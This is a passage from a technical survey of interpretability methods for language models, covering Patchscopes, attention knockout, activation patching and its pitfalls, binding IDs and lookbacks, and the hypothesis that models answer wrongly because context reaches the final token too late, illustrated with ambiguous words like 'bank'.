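Probes and lenses return labels or single tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, instead get a model to describe a state in words. They run the original prompt and save the state at position *i* and layer $\ell$. They then run a second prompt designed to elicit a description, such as a list of names with short definitions that ends in the placeholder "x". During this second run, they overwrite the placeholder's state at layer $\ell^*$:

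$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\left(h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $i^*$ is the position of the placeholder, and *f* leaves the state unchanged unless a different model runs the second prompt. The model then generates a description of that state.

One study took the state of the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and used each state to generate a description. The descriptions from layers 1 and 2 referred to a country in the United Kingdom, the one from layer 4 to a royal title, and the one from layer 6 to Diana herself. The state of "Wales" seems to take in more of the name at later layers.

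The second run contains nothing from the original prompt except the copied state, so any information about that prompt in its output must come from the state. However, the model that writes the description can add knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by comparing two description methods, on six kinds of facts, with a baseline that received the original text but no hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and a verbalizer trained to answer questions about hidden states both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On this benchmark, the descriptions provided no information beyond what was available from the prompt.

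The researchers then trained the model under study on facts about invented people, but did not train the describing model on them. Both description methods scored zero. In the reverse test, only the describing model was trained on the facts, so a faithful description should have left them out. The descriptions still gave the attribute from those facts in 12 to 50% of cases. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was scored as correct if any of its many attempts was right.

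Suppose a second run of the model receives the internal state at "bank" from John's prompt and produces the description "the side of a river". The original run may have already determined that sense of "bank", or the state may contain only some information about "fishing", from which the second run inferred a river. A text-only baseline shows whether the second explanation is possible, but it can't rule out the first.

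### Attention knockout

Attention knockout prevents chosen tokens from reading other chosen tokens at chosen layers. The researcher adds a term to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}$$

Setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight from token *i* to token *j* zero, and the other entries of $M$ are zero. The causal mask blocks later tokens in the same way.

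If blocking attention from the question's tokens to "bank" in layers 10 to 15 changes the answer, the model was relying on that attention. But the remaining attention weights must still sum to one, so blocking "bank" increases attention to other tokens, which can itself affect the answer.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the information may still reach the answer another way. If the question mark is blocked from attending to "fishing", it can still get the information through "bank", and possibly through "ATM". Blocking every later token from attending to "fishing" at every layer rules this out, but it shows little more than deleting the word would. Experiments that block only some tokens or layers are more informative.

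### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which normally continue with "Paris" and "Rome". The method takes three runs. The first saves the states of the donor prompt, and the second records the normal output of the recipient prompt. The third runs the recipient prompt again but replaces one state with the donor's:

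$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{donor})$$

After a state is replaced, all later computation uses the new one. If copying a state from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt makes the model continue with "Paris", that state was enough to change the city the model names.

Here is a made-up example with John's question about the ATM. In the donor prompt he is paying in a cheque, and the log-odds gap between "yes" and "no" is +2 nats. In the recipient prompt he is fishing, and the gap is −1. After patching one state, the gap in the fishing prompt becomes +0.5. Recovery is the share of the original difference that the patch makes up:

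$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{recipient}}}{g_{\text{donor}} - g_{\text{recipient}}} = \frac{0.5 - (-1)}{2 - (-1)} = 0.5$$

The patch moved the model halfway from its fishing answer to its cheque answer, but it doesn't follow that the state contains half the information about the cheque.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. The patched gap is above zero, so the answer flips to "yes", and a researcher who counts flips would record complete success. A patched gap of −0.1 would count as a failure by that measure, although it would be a recovery of 0.3. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, the probability of "yes" is 27% in the recipient run, 62% after the patch and 88% in the donor run, so recovery on the probability scale is 0.58. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) and *How to use and interpret activation patching*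 (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discuss such choices.

Mazaheri's results depended on the measure. Patching only the last token hardly changed how often the model switched to the predicted answer, but it did move the margin between the answers. Patching the last twelve tokens raised the switching rate by 34 percentage points. The results also depended on the choice of donors. In a second task, he paired donors and recipients at random four times and tested 42 components each time. Between 15 and 23 components had significant effects in each pairing, but only 14 had them in all four.

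High recovery from patching one layer singles out that layer only if patching other layers recovers less. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that, in one small model, average recovery was about 1 or higher at every layer, including the earliest. The patches therefore changed the outcome but couldn't show which layers computed it.

### Sufficient and necessary states

Suppose the model wrongly says that John can use an ATM when the prompt mentions only fishing, but answers correctly when the prompt says "riverbank". If copying a state from the successful run into the failed one corrects the answer, that state is sufficient in that setting, but it may not be necessary. It is necessary there if removing or replacing it in the successful run breaks the answer, though this doesn't show that it is sufficient.

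In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), giving clean inputs to the attention sublayer in layer 2 restored full accuracy on a copying task. That sublayer was therefore sufficient, but it wasn't necessary, because attention in layer 1 had already written the answer into the residual stream.

A similar case can arise when two attention heads both carry the cue. If a later MLP needs the cue from only one of them, patching either head into a failed run repairs the answer, and removing only one from a successful run leaves the answer intact. If the MLP needs the cue from both, patching one alone doesn't repair the answer, and removing one breaks it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measured effect of a patch generally includes such interactions with other components. The interactions grow with the distance between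 the original and patched states, and are negligible when the model is close to linear between them.

To test whether a component is necessary, researchers usually ablate it, which means replacing its state or output with zeros or an average. Any severe damage can lower accuracy, so the test should include a question that doesn't need the information being tested. When Mazaheri replaced the hidden states at layer 39 with an average, accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%, but accuracy on the question about the question mark didn't fall.

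Other components may also compensate for an ablation, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the component normally does nothing. Later layers may similarly undo a patch. When Mazaheri patched the end of the prompt at layer 33, the new language had disappeared from the lens reading by a later set of layers. About half of the effect survived when he patched at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. He suspects that later layers drew on the unchanged passage again and restored the old language. He didn't test this by blocking access to the passage after the patch, so the new state may have faded on its own. A patch that later layers overwrite could also leave the output unchanged, which *PatchLens* treats as a sign that the information was encoded elsewhere.

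### When a patch carries the answer

Patching can also produce a large effect that was certain in advance. Replacing the final token's last-layer state with the donor's gives the donor's predictions exactly, because the model predicts from that state alone. Recovery is then 1 for any two prompts with different gaps. In the layers just below, the final token's state may already contain most of the donor's answer, so patching there can turn "no" into "yes" without transferring anything about fishing or cheques. This answer-transplant problem is especially serious when the donor's state is taken after the model has reasoned its way to an answer. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies states from a run with written reasoning into the final token of a run that answers directly.

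Mazaheri's tables of languages and symbols help show whether a patch transfers a cue or an answer. Suppose the recipient's passage is in Japanese, and its table pairs Japanese with K and Turkish with Z. The donor's passage is in Turkish, but its table doesn't contain Z, so the donor's own answer would be another symbol. If a patch makes the model answer Z, the model must have taken "Turkish" from the donor and looked it up in the recipient's table.

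Patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect of this kind. At layer 36, the model chose the predicted symbol 11 percentage points more often than the other wrong answers, and at layers 39 to 45 the difference was 23 to 40 points. Mazaheri considers only the results from layers 36 to 42 interpretable, because deeper patches replace the late computation entirely. By layer 48, accuracy on the recipient's original question had fallen from 92% to 19%. The cut-off is rough, because each successful transfer also counts as an error on the original question.

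Well-chosen donors can expose a transplant in other designs:

- A donor with the same answer but a different computation should have little effect. If it moves the output as much as the main donor does, the patch may only be making a familiar answer more likely, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out.
- A donor that differs in some other variable should also have little effect. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), patches at the position of one input changed the answer only when the donor differed in that input, and not when it differed in either of the other two.
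- A donor with the same format but unrelated content shows how much of the effect comes from the format alone. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors with randomly chosen tokens for this, along with patches to randomly chosen attention heads.

Another check is to patch a recipient prompt in which the cue doesn't apply. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues require a patch to shift the answer when the hidden constraint is active and to leave it nearly unchanged when the constraint is absent. A patch that copied over the answer "drive" would probably shift the output in both cases.

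### States the model never produces

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius *r*. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first number of $(r, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from the centre. They prove that swapping individual numbers between natural states can produce a state outside the natural region for nearly any shape of that region.

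Leaving the natural region may be harmless. If the next step multiplies the state by a matrix *W* and the unnatural part *v* satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. But the new state may activate a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts. If that pathway happens to give the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that doesn't explain the model's normal behavior.

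Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far an intervention moves a model from its natural states were worse than chance at detecting successes that relied on a planted pathway. A check on later layers worked much better. It kept each neuron within its range in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The check became unreliable when the pathway combined normal values of individual neurons in an abnormal way.

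It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on a grammar task. That method searched for a direction in the state that would change the answer, and the researchers had excluded the direction known to carry the relevant property. Searching for such a direction seems riskier than copying a whole state from a real prompt. Whole-state patching can still create unnatural combinations, for example by putting the state for "bank" from a sentence about a man with a cheque into a sentence about fishing.

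### A test case with ambiguous words

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) applied several of these methods to words like "bank" in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each pair of sentences, they compared the ambiguous word's two states by cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. They also compared the logit lens predictions for the two states.

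In the 64-layer Qwen model, the median distance between the two senses rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in late layers, where the predictions differed most. The other two models showed the same pattern. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports a similar partial fall in distance when a model processes right and wrong answers.

Scott and colleagues conclude that the predictions separate most where the states are closest together. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the distance between states in the late layers is below its middle-layer peak but no smaller than in the early layers. In Qwen's final layer, it rises again to 0.50. The result is still a useful warning about similarity scores. Similar states can produce different predictions because cosine distance combines all directions in a state, while the choice between two next words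 depends on only one.

The researchers also swapped the states of the ambiguous word between sentences, layer by layer, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. For Qwen, the overlap was about 24% in early layers, 66 to 69% in middle layers and 95% in late layers. They take this as causal evidence that late-layer states determine the output.

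The paper doesn't say which token the predictions come from, but the 95% overlap in the late layers almost certainly means they come from the ambiguous word itself. A patch to "bank" in the last layer can't affect any later token, because no layers remain in which a later token could attend to it. If the predictions do come from "bank", late swaps transfer the answer directly, and near-complete success was guaranteed. The middle layers are more informative, because the swapped state still had to pass through many layers that could draw information from the original sentence.

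A separate problem is that the paper's example of a patching pair, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", puts the cue after "bank". The causal mask therefore makes the state of "bank" identical in both sentences at every layer, and swapping it would change nothing. This pair isn't in the paper's list of patching sentences. The listed pair is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", in which the words before "bank" differ. The separate list for the distance measurements does include pairs with the cue after the word, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The distance between the two states of "pen" is zero in every layer, so such pairs can lower the averages but can't create the rise and fall.

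Many of the patching pairs change the grammar along with the sense. "She will see you tomorrow morning" and "Her will is very strong indeed" require different kinds of word after "will", so a swap could change the prediction by transferring a part of speech. A minimal pair with the cue before the ambiguous word, like John's fishing and cheque prompts, would avoid this problem.

To study how context reaches a question, the experiment would also have to patch "bank" and measure the answer at the question mark. Patching at later layers would have less and less effect, and the layer at which the effect disappeared would show where information stopped moving from "bank" to the rest of the prompt.

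## How context reaches the final token when the answer is right

To find where a model goes wrong about John and the bank, it helps to look first at how context reaches the final token when the answer is right. Researchers have traced this route for simpler prompts, where the answer is a word the model learned in training or can find in the passage.

### Recalling a fact from training

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how context reaches the final token in two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". In this prompt, "Beats Music" is the subject and "is owned by" expresses the relation.

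In one experiment, attention knockout stopped the final token from attending to either the subject or the other words, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

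Meanwhile, the subject's state is still developing. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of the subject and measured the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

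The final token then has to extract one attribute from this collection. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the final token ranked the right answer first in at least one layer. The figure fell to 30.2% when the final token couldn't read the subject. In the subject's state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads were selecting it from many associations rather than copying the strongest one. When the researchers fed the attention sublayers a version of the subject's state from an early layer, successful extractions fell by up to half. An unfinished subject state is therefore a poor source for the answer even if the final token reads it. The critical window, meaning the layers in which the final token reads the subject, therefore matters to the view that context arrives too late.

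Knockout over a few layers can't block information that has already moved in earlier layers. The roles of the attention and MLP sublayers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, attention in early layers contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token.

### Tying each attribute to its owner

Suppose a passage says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob's location, a model must use the passage to connect him to Thailand, because nothing it learned in training links him to either country.

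Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds a matching tag, a binding ID, to the two members of each pair. For entity *e* and attribute *a* in pair number *k*, the states are roughly

$$h_{\text{entity}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{attribute}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The *f* terms represent the words, and the *b* terms represent the tags. The model answers a question about Bob by finding the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

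If this is right, it should be possible to swap the tags without changing the words. The researchers estimated $b_A(2) - b_A(1)$ by averaging the difference between second and first attributes over 500 samples. They added the result to the states of "France" and subtracted it from those of "Thailand". In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. When the researchers swapped the tags on both the names and the countries, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

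The tags don't simply record a word's position in the text. When the researchers altered the position information so that the two names appeared to trade places, the answers hardly changed. The tags also work across tasks. In a version with three people, tags taken from a task about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors, which is about the same as guessing.

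Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model that Feng and Steinhardt tested used binding IDs. Binding IDs also support further steps of reasoning. In one task, LLaMA-65B had to work out which city a person lived in and then look up the favourite colour of whoever lived there. Swapping one set of binding IDs lowered accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping both sets restored it to 71–77%. But these experiments changed a token's states at every layer at once, so they don't show at which layers the model writes or reads the binding IDs.

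### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) analyzed language models layer by layer. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and further tests used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

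The researchers used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that tests a prediction. They first wrote down the steps they thought the model follows, then worked out which answer those steps would produce after a given patch. They counted how often the model gave that answer.

The proposed steps rely on ordering IDs, which mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The model stores the IDs of a character and an object at the token for the drink that goes with them. When a question mentions the same character and object, the final token uses their IDs to find the drink's ID, then uses that ID to find the drink. The researchers call this retrieval a lookback. In a lookback, the final token holds a pointer, an earlier token holds a matching address, and attention brings what is stored beside the address to the final token.

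In the most revealing test, the recipient story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. The donor story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so its right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the state of the final token, a colon, from the donor to the recipient.

From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the copied state already contained the donor's answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which was wrong for both prompts. The donor's story contained no beer, so the copied state can't have supplied that answer directly. It must have represented something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the recipient story.

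Other patches located the earlier steps. For example, the researchers replaced the states of "beer" and "coffee" with their states from a story that mentioned the drinks in the opposite order. This switched the answer to the other drink most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Exchanging the states of the characters and objects had little effect by itself, because the pointer and the address both changed and still matched. When they also kept the drinks' states fixed, the exchange switched the answer in layers 20 to 34.

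| Layers | Tokens | Information that patches revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Which came first and which second |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | The order of the drink and of its character and object |
| 34–52 | Final token | Whether the right drink is the first or second |
| 56 onwards | Final token | The drink itself |

A similar pattern appeared when the story added that one character could see the other's actions. The researchers tried to make the model treat this as true in a story where it was false. Patching the sentence that stated it worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both places, because the information was by then divided between an address in one and a pointer in the other.

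The tests used 80 prompts, all of which the model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the basic stories correctly and 92% of those that specified who could see whom, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 72% and 31% correctly. The experiments don't show which step fails in the smaller model.

### Longer lists need more than order

In a story with only two characters, everything is either first or last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone worked poorly for groups in the middle of the list.

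Here is a short version of their design. The recipient prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, then asks what Tim loves. The donor pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, then asks what Ann loves. After the researchers copy the donor's final-token state into the recipient, the answer shows what that state contained:

- "Jam" means that it pointed to the second pair, which is positional retrieval.
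- "Ale" means that it pointed to whatever goes with Ann, which is lexical retrieval.
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the word "pie", which is reflexive retrieval.

The causal mask makes reflexive retrieval necessary for some questions. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't look for a name whose state contains information about tea, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't attend to it. Instead, the model copies a reference to "Tim" into the state of "tea" in the context. It then copies this reference to "tea" in the question and on to the final token, where it uses the reference to find "Tim".

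"Pie" was also the donor's answer, so the patch could have copied the word itself. To check, the researchers changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the recipient. Patching at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The state therefore held a pointer at the first of these layers and the answer itself at the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the nine models, the final token held such pointers at layers 16 to 18.

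Group order almost completely determined the answer at the two ends of a 20-group list, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups near the indicated one, so the model may have represented position only roughly. Lexical retrieval helped most when the answer was the last item in its group, and reflexive retrieval when it was the first.

The researchers combined the three into a formula for the score of the answer in group *i*:

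$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve that widens towards the middle of the list, and the other two each add to the score of a single group. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's average answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a rule that always picked group $i_P$ scored 0.44. That rule is a weak baseline because it gives neighbouring groups no probability, and it does worse than assigning equal probability to every group. The bell curve alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the item asked for. Adding the other two signals improved the predictions, but by less than the gap between 0.44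 and 0.95.

The overall pattern held in all nine models, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Adding filler sentences between groups weakened lexical retrieval and blurred the positional signal further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be why models tend to miss information in the middle of long prompts.

### Choosing an option and then its letter

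A multiple-choice question adds a step, because the model has to output the letter of the right option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies this step in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). Each prompt gave a question and four lettered options, and ended with the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket. Most of the questions were about school science.

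The researchers trained linear probes to identify the winning option. At the line break after the last option, the probes reached high accuracy in the intermediate layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer prefix, accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply.

To test whether the probes detected the option's text or its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the texts in place and reused the same probes. At the line break, the probes could still predict from the middle layers which text the model had chosen, but not its new letter. Near the opening bracket, they could predict the letter but no longer the position of the text. The researchers conclude that the model first selects the content and then binds it to a letter.

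Patching only the part of the state that the probe used had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but it had a large effect at the opening bracket, where recovery exceeded 1. So the early signal is readable, but this test doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe may have missed the directions that affect the answer, or the model may compute its choice from the separate options later. The effect at the bracket is less surprising, since the bracket is the final token.

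The line breaks after individual options provide better causal evidence. To make the recipient prompts, the researchers swapped either the letters or the texts of the right option and another option. They then copied a single "this option is right" direction from the original prompt to the option with the same letter. Recovery was 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen, so this signal affects the answer.

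When Wong and colleagues matched options by text, recovery was between −0.28 and 0.05. They take the difference as a sign that the signal follows the letter. But the same text is correct in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one "correct" signal with another and should change little whether or not the signal follows the letter.

Copying the whole state between options with the same text gave recoveries of 0.70 to 1.02. Some of these patches were between prompts that differed only in which letter each text had, so the state at the line break must also have carried information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt found something similar in another model, Tulu-13B, when the options came before the text to classify. Copying only the states of each option's last two tokens almost completely changed which letter the model connected with "Positive" and which with "Negative". Those two tokens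 were the same in both prompts, so their states must have combined the option with its letter. The late step in Wong and colleagues' account may therefore mainly retrieve a letter that the model has already stored with each option.

### A summary, or a fetch when needed

Before the answer appears at the final token, that token's state could hold a summary of the context, with enough of the passage's facts to answer from that state alone. Alternatively, the facts could stay at their own tokens until the question determines which one is needed, and the final token could then retrieve it. If the final token holds a summary, an error should be visible in its state. If it retrieves a fact instead, the error may come from a badly formed state in the passage, a pointer to the wrong place, or retrieval before the passage's state is ready.

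The causal mask prevents a question from affecting the states of a passage that precedes it, which is one reason to expect later tokens to fetch information from the passage. Prakash and colleagues suggest that, because the model processes the passage without access to the question, training favours storing useful information at an address where later tokens can retrieve it.

Their "beer" result is strong evidence for fetching in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. If the final token had held a summary of the donor's story at layer 40, the patched model should have been able to answer "tea". The "cod" test also supports fetching in Gemma-2-2B, and the work on factual recall describes a comparable step in GPT-2 and GPT-J, where the source is the subject's state.

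Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used knockout to test how much of the passage the question's tokens need to read. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks where the medicine is. Blocking the final token from reading "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%, and blocking the token after "medicine" as well lowered it to 8%. The final token therefore relies heavily on the question's mention of the medicine. But when the researchers stopped that word from reading any of the objects or boxes in the passage, at every layer, accuracy was still 90%. For this kind of question, the word itself is enough for the final token to find the right box.

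The result differs when the question asks what is in a particular box, because the answer then comes first in its pair. The model needs a reflexive pointer, which the question's tokens have to collect from the passage. Blocking these tokens from attending to the matching box and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 lowered accuracy to 6%. For some questions, then, the question's tokens must take in context before the final token can retrieve the answer.

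*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports related results for long documents. In one test, the question led to a passage that only referred to a second passage, which contained the answer. The model failed when the second passage was unavailable, even if it had originally processed the whole document with full attention. The stored states of the first passage contained nothing usable from the second, so the model had to connect the two while generating. In another test, a passage became visible only when the model began to name it in its reply. The model almost never copied from it correctly, but always did after reprocessing the question with the passage visible. The model answered some simpler copying questions without reprocessing.

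The best evidence for a summary comes from tasks in which the answer isn't written in the prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave several Llama and Qwen models pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". In Llama-3.1-70B, the main directions of variation in the final token's states changed quickly until about layers 36 to 40, then stayed fairly stable. As the number of examples increased to about 24, the relations between concepts in these states depended less on which examples the prompt contained. Attention heads in early and middle layers built this structure from the context. The researchers tested the structure by patching it, removing it and keeping only it, and they conclude that the model's predictions depend on it.

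The final token in that task combines information from the examples and the description. It may still hold only the information needed to predict the next word, in which case patching a late state would just transfer the answer. Mazaheri's probes more strongly suggest a wider summary, since they could often identify a passage's language even when the question didn't depend on it.

For facts stated in the prompt, the causal evidence favours fetching, sometimes after a pointer has been stored at the question's tokens. Multiple choice is mixed, because the end of each option holds a small summary of that option, which the model can fetch from later.

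The car wash question requires an inference because the need to bring the car is unstated, whereas "beer" appears in the story and can be retrieved at the final token. The model must infer that need either at an earlier token, from which the final token can retrieve it, or at the final token itself, from the goal and the two options.

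## The view that context is integrated too late

If the final token reads information from the states of earlier tokens, those states must already contain that information. Lepori and colleagues propose that some wrong answers occur because the final token reads them too early. They call this the race conditions hypothesis, after a software fault in which two processes run at the same time even though one needs the other to finish first.

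In John's question, one process moves information from the cue to "bank", the subject of the question, and the other moves it from "bank" to the question's tokens. Both happen over the same layers, so the question's tokens may receive information from "bank" while the representation of "bank" still fits the financial meaning.

The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that information about the subject moves to the question's tokens only within a certain range of layers, called the critical window, so changes to the subject's state above this window don't affect the answer. The second is that the model fails because the subject's state is still incomplete when the window ends. The hypothesis needs both claims, because without a window, a sense of the subject that the model resolved late could still affect the answer, and if every subject's state were complete in time, the window wouldn't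 cause failures.

This would explain how a model can use a cue in one reply and ignore it in the next. Mozer and colleagues report a 2025 exchange in which a user told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When the user asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, the model gave advice suited to a river bank. When the user next asked about an ATM at this bank, the model replied that Fred was highly likely to find one. On the race account, the state of "bank" may have represented a riverside in the upper layers both times, but the tokens of the ATM question may have used the state from lower layers, before it represented a riverside.

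### Questions surrounded by irrelevant text

To test the hypothesis, Lepori and colleagues needed many prompts on which a model sometimes fails. Each prompt has a cue, such as "I am holding a fishing rod", a subject, such as "I see a bank", and a yes/no question about the subject. The questions come in pairs with opposite answers, and random guessing gets both right 25% of the time. Zero to five random Wikipedia sentences appear before or after the cue as distractors. The researchers drew three sets of distractors for each cue.

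| Dataset | Example of a cue | Question pair | Pairs per setting | Gemma-2-9B accuracy in the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | I am holding a fishing rod | Is it a geographical feature / a financial institution? | 120 | 50% |
| Facts | The capital city of Egypt was just renamed from Cairo to Beirut | Is the capital city of Egypt named Beirut / Cairo? | 741 | 49% |
| Gender | The soldier is somebody's grandmother | Is the soldier a woman / a man? | 240 | 85% |

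A setting is one combination of the number of distractors and the position of the cue among them. The main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with 42 layers. The appendices report the main interventions on Llama-2-13B and, for word senses only, on the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B.

Without distractors, Gemma-2-9B answered almost everything correctly. Its accuracy fell with more distractors, and it often did better when the cue came before them. On word senses, it did worst when the cue was in the middle. The longest prompts had only about 100 to 200 tokens, so the drop in accuracy wasn't due to very long documents.

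For the experiments on internal states, the researchers picked the setting in each dataset with accuracy closest to 50%, which left room for an intervention to raise or lower it. For the word-sense dataset, that setting had two distractors before the cue and one after it. In the gender dataset, the closest setting had 85% accuracy. Unless accuracy fell below 15% in some other setting, it was always at least 85%, so distractors lowered accuracy much less there than in the other two datasets.

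### Evidence for a window

The researchers first measured how much attention the subject receives. For each layer, they summed the attention weights from all later tokens to the subject, across all heads. In all three datasets, the total peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

A large attention weight shows that a head reads from the subject, but not what the head copies or whether the answer depends on what it copies. In Gemma-2-2B, attention to the subject was high from about layer 7 to layer 18, although the other tests placed the end of the window near layer 10. Either the later attention doesn't affect the answer, or the window ends later than those tests indicated.

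The second measurement used the logit lens on the final token. For questions whose right answer is "yes", the researchers averaged the log-odds gap over those the model answered correctly and subtracted the average over those it got wrong. They did the same for the "no" questions. Suppose that at layer 25 the gap averages +3 nats for the "yes" questions the model will get right and +1 for those it will get wrong. The difference of 2 nats would show that the final token's state already varies with the answer the model will give.

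In Gemma-2-9B, this difference stayed near zero through the first half of the layers and became clear at around layer 20. The researchers put the end of the window there or shortly after. The subtraction was necessary because the raw lens was biased towards "no" in the first half of the layers and towards "yes" in the second half, regardless of the question. Between layers 20 and 30, its output was closer to "yes" even on questions the model ultimately answered "no". The final token's state at layer 20 therefore contains evidence of the coming answer, but the output step can't yet decode the answer from it. The appearance of that evidence also doesn't show that the final token has stopped receiving information from the subject.

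The order in which information becomes readable can also mislead. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that when Llama 3 was given questions that chain several facts together, a decoder could often find the final answer at an earlier layer than the intermediate fact the answer supposedly depends on. This pattern, which the paper calls *layer-order inversion*, became more common as the chain grew longer.

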